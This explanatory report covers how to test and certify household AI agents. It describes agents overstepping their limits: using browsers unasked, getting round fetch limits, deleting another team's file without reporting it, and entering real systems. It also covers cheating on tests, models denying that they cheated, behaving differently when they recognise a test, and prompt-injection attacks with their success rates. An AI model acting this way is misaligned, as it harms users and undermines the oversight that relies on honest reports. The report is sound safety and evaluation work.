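*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. A laboratory can do that, but the family bought an agent to use the live web.

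### Reports from people's own computers

In June 2026 the software developer Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, described asking an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 about a stray scrollbar in a program he was writing. He gave it a screenshot and a one-line instruction to look for the cause in the outside code his program used, then left the room.

When he came back, his computer was opening a window in his usual Firefox browser, and later it opened Safari too. He had not told the agent to use a browser. The agent had written its own test pages and searched the open windows on his machine for the one to screenshot. It had also changed his program's templates so that a page would simulate a keystroke as soon as it loaded, and set up a small local web server to collect measurements. Partway through, the session switched to another Claude model, which found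 and tested a fix.

Willison seems to have been more fascinated than annoyed, and he reports no damage. But he is a programmer and could work out what had happened. On a family's computer, the open windows might include a bank account or a message from a doctor.

Other users have reported real losses. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a collection of 3,607 incidents that people described in public posts. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories:

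| Category or severity | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 1,566 | 43.4% |
| Destructive actions | 622 | 17.2% |
| Unauthorised access | 237 | 6.6% |
| Unauthorised communication | 73 | 2.0% |
| Severe harm (irreversible or critical) | 121 | 3.4% |

Nobody has verified these reports. The published ones come from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, which programmers use much more than families do. The collection has no count of successful tasks, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. It does give some idea of severity, since the model rated 78.8% of the incidents as negligible or minor.

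Developers have seen similar behaviour. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had sent emails without authorisation.

### Four causes

The police tip happened mainly because an instruction left something out. A longer list of rules would have prevented that particular tip. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thinks some of its cases might not have happened if the tasks had specified what was in and out of scope, but that the company also concedes Claude gets ambiguous and impossible tasks every day.

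An agent can also act on a wrong belief about its surroundings. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had entered real outside systems during security tests, in some cases while describing those systems as simulated. It had first taken these descriptions at face value, but later concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and explained away considerable evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. A household agent might make more mundane mistakes, such as treating a live booking page as a preview or sending a school report to the wrong one of two contacts called Sam.

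Willison's agent went further than he intended in pursuing its task. He wanted to know why there was a scrollbar, and the agent used his browsers and his program's files to find out. Two of the other kinds of unintended action Anthropic describes are similar. Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and it used URL shorteners to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. A household agent might similarly try to get around a shop's limit of two concert tickets per customer when the family needs four.

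Finally, steps that are each permitted can be harmful together. Suppose the agent frees space in the mailbox by saving attachments to the family's cloud folder and deleting the emails. A month later, another parent asks it to delete files that nobody has opened for two years. Both requests are sensible, and either alone would have left a copy of the tenancy agreement, but carrying out both deletes it entirely. Something similar but harmless happened in Willison's session. Listing windows, taking a screenshot and running a local server are all routine for a developer, but together they let the agent see and measure pages in a browser that he had not connected to it.

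| Example | Main cause | What else contributed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | Instruction left something out | The model invented a statement | None known, because the tip went to spam |
| Security tests | Wrong belief about the surroundings | Pursuit of the task past its bounds | Unauthorised access to real systems |
| Willison's browsers | Pursuit of the task past its bounds | Permitted steps combined | None reported |
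| Web-address shorteners | Pursuit of the task past its bounds | A limit the agent could get around | Minimal, according to Anthropic |
| Lost tenancy agreement (invented) | Permitted steps harmful together | Neither parent knew of the other's request | An important document lost |

A certifier needs to know what caused a harmful action because different causes need different remedies. Clearer default instructions help with omissions but do little for an agent that is mistaken about where it is operating. An agent that looks for ways around limits may also try to get around the new instructions.

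### Why nobody can test every sequence

A laboratory cannot test everything the agent might do. With 20 tools and 10 steps, one tool call per step, there are 20^10 possible sequences, or about 10^13. At one sequence a second, testing them all would take about 324,000 years.

Even that number is too small, because the calculation counts all uses of a tool as the same. "Send mail" is one tool whether the agent thanks a grandmother or sends a medical letter to the whole class. If each tool had just ten meaningfully different uses, there would be 200^10 sequences, or about 10^23. The outcome of each sequence also depends on what is in the inbox at the time.

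Most of these sequences make no sense, such as checking the weather ten times in a row, so a laboratory can concentrate on the ones that are likely to occur. Behavioural tests have to work this way, but somebody has to guess which sequences are likely. The people who wrote Haiku's instructions thought of logins, purchases and personal data, the obvious dangers of letting a model use web pages, but they did not think of the form.

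### What an auditor can still check

An auditor can examine the effects of tools without following every route to them. Twenty tools form only 190 pairs, which one person could review in about 32 hours at ten minutes a pair. The 1,140 groups of three would take 190 hours at the same pace, which might be worth it for a product with millions of users.

For each tool, the auditor would ask what the worst permitted use is and what it would take to undo it. Whether it can be undone often depends on other people, since an email can't be taken back once someone has read it. Time matters too, because a deletion may be reversible for 30 days and final after that.

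For the household agent, part of the list might look like this:

| Action or pair | What could go wrong with no attacker | Can the family undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete mail | The only copy of a document disappears | Yes, while the mail service keeps deleted messages |
| Delete mail, empty the bin | The same | No, unless there is a backup |
| Read mail, post to a group chat | The neighbours see a hospital bill | No |
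| Read mail, request a password reset | The agent enters an account the family never connected | It can change the password, but may not be able to reverse what the agent did |
| Open a web page, submit a form | An organisation receives a false statement in the family's name | Only if the organisation cooperates |

This kind of audit works best when each tool does one narrow thing. A browser counts as one tool out of 20, yet the agent can use it to cancel insurance, apply for a loan or report a crime. Willison's agent could run commands on his computer, which let it build new tools that wouldn't have been on any auditor's list. An auditor should divide a browser into separate actions, such as reading a page, filling in a field, submitting a form and paying. This only helps if the harness can also tell these actions apart, for example to ask the user before submitting a form.

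Brinsa argues that approval should apply to a documented combination of model, permitted actions and protective controls. A consumer certificate could cover a version that only drafts email, while a version that also sends email would have to pass harder tests before being certified.

Those tests can include traps. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable shortcuts into programming tasks so that software can check whether an agent used one. Human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting when an agent takes a shortcut.

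A household version would be easy to build. A tester could put five gigabytes of family videos, with no backup, in the folder that is easiest to empty, and then ask the agent to free two gigabytes of storage. A program would then check whether the videos were still there. Another test could offer the agent a web form with real consequences and check whether the agent fills it in just because it can.

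### Measured rates, and how far they apply to a household

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The tracker covers 20 models and reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

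OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash most often, in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, so rates can differ almost eightfold between models from the same developer.

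In one test that closely resembles the full mailbox, the agent had to free up space in storage that several programming teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

Other kinds of cheating matter less at home. For example, a family has no scoring program for an agent to tamper with. The closest equivalent is a parent glancing at a message that reads "all done". The tracker also counts cheating rather than harm, so it can include cheats that hurt nobody and miss honest mistakes, such as buying the wrong non-refundable ticket.

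An average score also doesn't show whether the cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated in one of every 25 runs of each scenario. If the one bad scenario involved deleting other people's files, a family would want to know. Gray Swan sensibly keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge how many resemble household tasks.

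At a rate of 0.8%, an agent given 7,300 household tasks a year would cheat about 58 times. The real number is probably far lower, since the scenarios presumably include a tempting shortcut and many household tasks don't. Gray Swan's figures are more useful for choosing between models than for predicting how often an agent will cheat in one home.

Low-stakes cheating may still be a sign of more serious problems, as Cawley (2026) argues in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA also cites August research from Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. Neither source shows how to estimate the number of lost documents from a cheating rate.

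In a much larger experiment, described in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 20,111 agents based on six leading models to examine how cheating spreads. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among those that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Agents then worked on a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

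Most families will run only one agent for now, so the results on teams matter little to them. The last result is more relevant because a household agent keeps a memory. If the agent once got around a shop's purchase limit and the parent was pleased, a record of that might make it more likely to try something similar elsewhere. Vaid's experiments didn't cover shopping or household memory, but a certifier could test this by giving the agent such a record before a task begins.

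The closest figure for agents that have real tools and can affect real people comes from the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The institute had set the model a difficult security challenge, with live internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards, so the rate can't be applied to consumer tasks such as booking a campsite. Brinsa reports that newer Claude models started such an attack far less often when Anthropic replayed the case, though the institute was unsure whether this was because they recognised that they were being tested.

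A certifier also shouldn't rely on the agent to admit what it has done. The same institute tested five leading models for cheating on security tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A test for the household agent should therefore check the mailbox, card statement and cloud folder directly, and count each irreversible action the user had not authorised.

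## What a passed test proves: the statistics

In the summer of 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs tried to trick three of Anthropic's models with planted instructions, 720 times each, and never succeeded. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the test, which Anthropic commissioned. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times on each model. A successful attack would have done irreversible harm, such as fraud or a leak of private data. The models ran in auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its own automatic review switched on, the same attacks succeeded 42 times out of 720 (5.83%).

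The data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. But in October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so the result also matters to people who use Claude at home.

If an agent gets through 720 attack attempts without a failure, a certifier would want to know how high the true attack success rate could still be. It could be zero, but it could also be one in 1,000, since an agent with that rate would pass the same test about 49% of the time.

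### The highest rate a clean test allows

Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same chance *p*, whatever happened in the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks as *p* grows. By convention, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 720 attempts, this gives 0.42%, or about one in 240. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

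This 0.42% is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower. If the true rate were above 0.42%, the chance of a clean result would have been less than one in 20. The probability that the true rate is below 0.42% also depends on what one believed about the agent before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

Luck matters if a vendor can choose which tests to publish. An agent with a true rate of 0.42% has a 5% chance of a clean test. A vendor that ran 14 such tests, each with new scenarios, would more likely than not get at least one clean result to advertise. A certifier should therefore register each test before it starts and publish the result either way.

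A reported zero also means little without the number of trials. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. That is a large improvement, but 50 clean runs would leave an upper bound of 5.8% on the true rate, while 1,000 would lower it to 0.3%.

### Ten runs of the same scenario

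The 0.42% figure is calculated as if all 720 attempts were independent, but ten runs of one scenario probably aren't. A model that detects a forged invoice on the first run will usually detect it on the next nine.

This effect was strong in Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 5 without safeguards. Attempts succeeded in 11 of the 129 settings, whereas independent attempts with the same success rate would have succeeded in about 40.

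A certifier can avoid the problem by treating each scenario as one trial, which is clean only if all ten runs were clean. With 72 clean trials, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/72), or about 4.1%. This is a limit on the share of similar scenarios in which an attacker would get through at least once in ten runs. The success rate for a single run can't be higher than that share, so the 4.1% bound applies to it too.

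The upper bound is higher for any one kind of harm. If a third of the scenarios involved fraud, for example, only 24 trials would be relevant to it, and the upper bound for fraud would be 11.7%.

### From a target rate to a number of trials

The same equation can be solved for the number of clean trials that a target rate requires:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

A laboratory needs 29,956 independent trials without a failure to support a claim that an agent fails in fewer than one in 10,000 trials. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 47,400. Even an agent with a tenth of the target failure rate would have about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials, so a test that allows no failures would reject some good agents.

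Running 30,000 trials is feasible because a laboratory can run many copies of an agent at once. Writing 30,000 scenarios that differ in substance is harder. That is more than 400 times the 72 that Trajectory Labs had, and at an hour per scenario, one person would need about 15 years to write them.

Even a low success rate per attempt can become a substantial risk to a family over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For 100 attempts at 0.4%, that is 1 − 0.996^100, or about 33%. An agent could therefore pass all 720 attempts and still have about a one-in-three chance of falling for at least one of the next 100, if its true rate were close to the upper bound.

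| Target rate | Clean independent trials needed | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 63% |
| 1 in 250 (0.4%) | 748 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 0.01% |

The last column overstates the risk when an attacker keeps trying the same target. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on an older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The prediction for 100 is far too high, probably because some targets resist almost every attack while others fail after a few attempts.

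Clustering doesn't change the expected total across many families. If a million families each receive one planted message and the success rate is 0.4%, the expected number of successes is 4,000. But the actual number could be far higher or lower, because the same message can succeed or fail for every family that receives it.

### An attack from outside the test

Strictly, the upper bound assumes that the test scenarios are a random sample of all the situations the agent will meet, and nobody can draw such a sample for a household. Trajectory Labs' result therefore applies only to situations like those in its test. The company also used its own browser connection for every model instead of the browser extensions that Anthropic and OpenAI supply. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic review by the time the results came out.

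In late August, security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an attack from outside the test set had worked against Opus 5 in auto mode in up to 80% of attempts (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*). His samples were small, with the attack succeeding in three or four of five runs.

Five runs are far too few to estimate a rate precisely, but they can rule out a very low one. At a true rate of 0.42%, the chance of three or more successes in five runs is less than one in a million. This doesn't contradict Trajectory Labs' result, because the two tests measured different attacks. Willison (2026) accepted a reader's point that Rehberger's attack was not a classic prompt injection, though the distinction would matter little to a family whose agent had been hijacked.

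Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that Anthropic regards auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier (software that sorts actions into safe and risky), not a security guarantee. In the company's view, the real protection comes from isolating the agent within the operating system and controlling its network connections.

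This is a reasonable engineering position, and Anthropic did warn in its August announcement that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". But it also reported there that no attack had succeeded, and few readers would have guessed that it didn't regard the feature as a security boundary. A certifier should ask the vendor which protections it will guarantee, and describe the others as reducing risk. Weeks before Rehberger's report, Willison (2026) welcomed the 720-attempt result but asked for more independent confirmation. He also described a different attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop.

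### Averages and chosen attacks

Users of most products run into faults more or less by chance, so the average failure rate is a fair guide to what a buyer will experience. An attacker, however, searches for a fault and then reuses it. Suppose 71 of 72 kinds of attack never work on the household agent and one works half the time. The average success rate is 0.7%, but an attacker who finds the one that works will succeed 50% of the time.

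OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra uses both kinds of measure. For jailbreaks, it reports the worst case, in which an attacker gets *n* attempts, can adjust its strategy after each answer, and succeeds if any attempt produces unsafe help. For indirect prompt injection, it reports an average per query, and the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. A 0.21% failure rate is a good result against OpenAI's automated attacker, but a few attacks that nearly always work could account for it.

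A certificate should give the average, as well as the share of scenarios that skilled attackers broke within a fixed time and number of attempts.

### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the agent behaves in the laboratory as it would at home. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI's concern is whether a model behaves better because it has detected the test.

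According to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested, especially when the scenarios were strange. Anthropic said it still considered the model safe, but called this an urgent sign that the scenarios needed to be more realistic.

Newer models show more awareness that they are being tested. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that GPT-6 Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half the runs of one contrived test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra's successor showed even more signs of evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects future models in this line to always be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes course. He adds that GPT-6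 Astra already recognised some tests without saying so in its written reasoning. Counting only the model's remarks would therefore underestimate how often it recognises a test.

A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the household agent resists every attack that it recognises as a test and falls for 2% of the others. A laboratory whose scenarios all look artificial to the agent would record zero failures whether it ran 720 attempts or 30,000.

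Nobody has shown that agents resist prompt injection better when they suspect a test. Most of the published evidence comes from tests of whether a model misbehaves on its own, and a model that suspects a trick in a laboratory may be just as suspicious of a real email. A certifier could check by running the same attacks in two settings, one obviously artificial and the other a realistic inbox with years of ordinary correspondence. If the agent did much better in the artificial setting, the certifier should disregard the artificial result.

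### Scenarios the vendor hasn't seen

Trajectory Labs withheld its 72 scenarios from Anthropic, so Anthropic could not train its models on them. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also withheld some attacks when it tested the classifier in auto mode. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that worked. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

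Across the shared and secret sets, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. The same caution should apply to Trajectory Labs' result of zero. Auto mode did very well in one test and noticeably worse in another.

Even secret scenarios may resemble those the vendor has trained on if the same attacker wrote both. OpenAI's card describes one way to check for this. Half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. A certifier could similarly change its team of attackers between rounds.

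The attackers should also develop their attacks against the product under test. Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. Against Anthropic's latest models, an average of only 0.09% of them succeeded, even without auto mode or other safeguards. That would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. With so few successes to prevent, the test could hardly measure how much protection auto mode adds. If attackers spent a month on the household agent itself, more of their attacks would succeed without safeguards, so the test could better measure how much the safeguards help.

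Tests based on real use help with a different problem, the agent's own mistakes. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody has to invent such tasks, so a laboratory can get the large samples needed to measure low failure rates. If all 54,000 tasks had been independent and free of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been about one in 18,000. But the tasks came from an AI company's staff, and the flags cover only misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitor noticed. Everyday tasks also contain few attacks, so these tests can't replace hostile testers.

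A household version of the test would need mail, calendars and shopping histories from families who had agreed to take part, along with copies of their accounts so that no real money moved. It would be expensive, and the volunteers would probably be more careful with computers than the average buyer.

### An older argument from safety engineering

Engineers had the same statistical problem when software began to control aircraft. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, two researchers at NASA, argued that testing alone could not establish the reliability of life-critical software. A common target was at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, which is about 114,000 years. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by nearly enough to make such a test practical.

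In the same year Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by considering how well a clean record predicts future performance. If an observer knows only that a program has run for some period without failing, there is only about an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. By the same reasoning, after the 720 failed attempts, the odds are roughly even that another 720 of the same kind would all fail too.

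A household agent doesn't need to be as reliable as an aircraft. A determined laboratory could show that an agent fails in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take 3 million tasks without a failure, or about 410 years of use by one family at 20 tasks a day. For agents, the number of trials is a smaller obstacle than the assumptions behind it, which are that the agent and the conditions it faces stay the same after the test. Unlike aircraft software, an agent faces attackers who can keep changing those conditions until it fails, and its makers replace it every few weeks.

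In September, OpenAI added a similar warning to its system card: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Because of this difficulty, Mirto and colleagues recommend combining scenario tests with explicit limits on what an agent may do by itself, monitoring in real use, and new evidence after release.

Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards gives their combined failure rate only if they fail independently. If the model obeys 0.4% of planted instructions and a separate checker misses 7% of the resulting actions, the product is 0.028%, or about one in 3,600. But an attack that fools the household agent's model may well fool its checker too, especially if both are language models. Butler and Finelli objected to assuming independence in aircraft software, where designers hoped that several separately written programs would not fail together. Showing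 that the failures were independent would have taken as much testing as showing that the whole system was reliable.

A fixed rule in ordinary code avoids much of this difficulty. If the household agent can pay only through a service that enforces a limit of $200 a month, an attacker can't take more than that through the agent, whether one planted email in 10,000 manipulates the model or one in ten.

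## Limits enforced outside the model

A $200 cap on the household agent's payments works only if something other than the model enforces it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was text, which a model can fail to follow. If the agent's login had lacked permission to delete mail, the mail service would have refused the deletions.

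Limits enforced outside the model suit a static audit better than any other part of an agent. The auditor can find the rule in the code or settings, look for ways around it, and confirm that it works by trying to break it a few times, because ordinary code usually produces the same result every time.

### Five limits on the household agent

A sandbox keeps the agent away from the rest of the family's computer. It might give the agent one folder and its own browser, with no access to the tax records or to the browser the parents use for banking. The auditor inspects which folders, programs and network connections the sandbox exposes, then tries to open an outside file from inside it. Even a perfect sandbox leaves the mailbox exposed, because the family connected it on purpose. A planted email could still get the agent to forward a bank statement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto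 mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, since someone has to configure each new capability.

The agent doesn't need the family's passwords. A service can instead issue it a token, a temporary key that permits only certain actions, such as reading mail but not sending it, and expires after an hour. The auditor lists what each token permits, checks that the harness keeps the token out of the text the model sees, and tries an expired token to confirm that the service refuses it. A token can still be misused before it expires, and an hour is long enough to copy an inbox. For a household, the most valuable restriction may be a filter that withholds password-reset emails and login codes from the agent, since these can be used to get into the family's other accounts.

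A list of permitted destinations sets out the websites an agent may contact and the people it may write to. The list matters because agents often try another route when one fails. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude could not upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check stopped it, and a list of permitted sites could have done the same. The auditor confirms that the network connection enforces the list, then tries an unlisted address, including through a redirect from a listed one. But a listed website may let anyone post on it, and a listed contact may be the wrong person to receive a medical letter. Families also want an agent to find shops they have never used, which may not be on the list.

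A spending cap is safest with the card issuer or payment service, where a fault in the harness can't change it. The auditor tries a purchase just over the limit, then several small ones at once that together exceed it, since software that checks the balance before recording the previous payment may approve them all. Even if a cap of $200 a month works, the family could still lose $2,400 in a year.

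Delays and undo make some otherwise final actions reversible. The mail service might keep deleted messages for 30 days in a bin that the agent can't empty, and the bank might hold a first payment to a new account for 24 hours. The auditor deletes a message through the agent and restores it, then looks for any tool that would let the agent skip the wait. These protections still fail if nobody notices the problem in time. Anthropic took 72 days to discover Haiku's false police tip. A 24-hour delay also doesn't work for buying concert tickets that sell out in ten minutes.

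### Faults in the code that enforces the limits

These limits work only if the code that enforces them is correct. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well automated tools find faults in OpenClaw's harness. Every part of the harness has the same access to the computer as the whole agent, so one fault can expose everything the agent can reach.

They first marked the points where outside data can lead to a powerful action. From these they derived five classes of weakness:

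- Prompt handling: outside text gets into the model's trusted instructions or its memory.
- Tool and skill execution: text from the model or a user alters a command or a file path.
- Permission and isolation: an action reaches files outside its sandbox.
- Network and communication: the agent contacts an address it should not, or writes a password into a log.
- Authentication and authorisation: the harness accepts a command from someone with no right to give it.

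The researchers collected 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, and recovered the faulty code for 446 of them. They wrote detection rules, called CLAWAUDIT, from the 229 of these published before April and tested the rules on the 217 later ones.

Existing tools did poorly on those later advisories. Semgrep Pro detected 21.7%, CodeQL 13.8%, and the two together 31.3%. Both tools cover common mistakes in web applications, but an agent does less common things, such as loading skills or opening an address that a model chose. With CLAWAUDIT's rules added, Semgrep detected 66.8% and CodeQL 75.1%.

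The scoring was generous, because a fault counted as detected if the tool flagged anything in a file that the repair later changed. Rules that flag a lot of code will sometimes flag such a file for an unrelated reason. On OpenClaw's code from early June, Semgrep raised 3,473 warnings and CodeQL 3,756, and only six of the 50 that the researchers inspected were genuine. A certifier could use such rules to decide where a skilled person should look, but should not treat a clean scan as a pass.

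Some faults leave no visible sign, such as an entry missing from a list of forbidden addresses. Even with the new rules, neither tool detected more than half of the 16 faults of this type. This is a good reason to require lists of what the agent may do rather than lists of what it may not. An entry missing from a list of permitted sites blocks a harmless site, while one missing from a list of forbidden sites lets the agent reach a harmful one.

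### Keeping strangers' text out of the plan

Even when every limit works, an attacker can misuse whatever the limits allow. Some designs therefore try to prevent a stranger's text from determining the agent's actions. The best known is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use one model to plan the agent's actions and another to read untrusted text.

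Suppose a parent says "pay the plumber's invoice". CaMeL would handle it roughly like this:

1. A planning model sees the request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program: find the plumber's latest email, get the amount and account number, and pay.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A reading model, which has no tools, extracts the amount and account number.
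4. The interpreter labels both values with their source and with who may see them. Anything it calculates from them gets the same labels.
5. Before paying, the interpreter checks the labels against a written policy, for example that an account number from an email must match one the family has saved.

If the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward a bank statement, the planning model never receives it, and the program has no step for forwarding anything. A forged invoice is harder to stop, because the attacker only has to change the account number. Protection then depends on the policy in step 5.

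In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands prove a general version of this idea for a small programming language. They show that changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value that counts as trusted. They also found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some cases where untrusted data influences a value indirectly, so an auditor would still have to examine the interpreter.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on office, banking, chat and travel tasks, which they divided among several cooperating agents. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. In each attack that succeeded against CaMeL, one agent had passed a stranger's text to another as part of an instruction, and the second agent's planning model had read it. The researchers' extended version, multi-CaMeL, sends such text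 through a separate channel, and no attack succeeded against it.

Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for most of the 12.9%. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5% of them, so this test could show little benefit for newer models. CaMeL's structure is a better argument for it, because if the planning model never sees an attack's text, rewording the attack can't add a step to the program.

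CaMeL makes agents less useful, however. On 112 tasks about managing industrial equipment, it lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the agent had to plan before seeing the data. For example, if the plumber's email says that the invoice is on a website, the program may have no step for opening the site.

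Planning ahead is harder still when the agent works by looking at a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice. The resulting plans averaged 213 lines. They report keeping up to 57% of the performance of leading models, but that figure allows five attempts at each task, which wouldn't be acceptable when the task is buying a train ticket. On the first attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 31 of the 109 test tasks (28%).

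Attackers can also exploit a branch already in the plan. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it because the plan included a branch for dealing with cookie notices. Having other models double-check the screen did not reliably prevent this.

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes several other systems that track where data came from. One of them, Fides, plans one step at a time while hiding untrusted text from the planner. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, Fides completed about as many tasks as CaMeL, but CaMeL used about twice as many tokens as an unprotected agent and Fides used about 30 times as many.

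### What formal verification proves

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program obeys a rule in every case, including cases nobody tested. It works well for an agent that follows a fixed workflow. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) turns such a workflow into a graph, with a node for each step and an arrow for each permitted move. To check that no payment can happen without approval, it removes every approval node and searches for a path from the start to the payment. If it finds none, every route to a payment must pass through an approval.

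Ten of the 18 workflows in the researchers' benchmark lacked a required approval step. They wrote the workflows themselves to test the software, so the figure doesn't show how common the fault is in real products. The proof also doesn't show whether the person reads what they approve, and it no longer holds if the agent changes its workflow while running.

A household agent rarely has a fixed workflow. If a parent asks it to sort out a camping trip, it works out the steps as it goes, and nobody can check a plan before it exists. With CaMeL, though, there is a moment after the model has written the program and before the program runs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, use that moment to check every path through the program against a set of rules. One rule looks like this:

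AG(the plan sends money → neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source)

AG means "in every state, on every path". If the program breaks a rule, the checker returns the path that breaks it and the planning model tries again. This rule would always reject "pay the plumber's invoice", because the amount comes from the plumber's email. The parent would have to type in the amount. Some facts, such as the actual sum, are known only when the program runs, so CaMeL still has to check them then.

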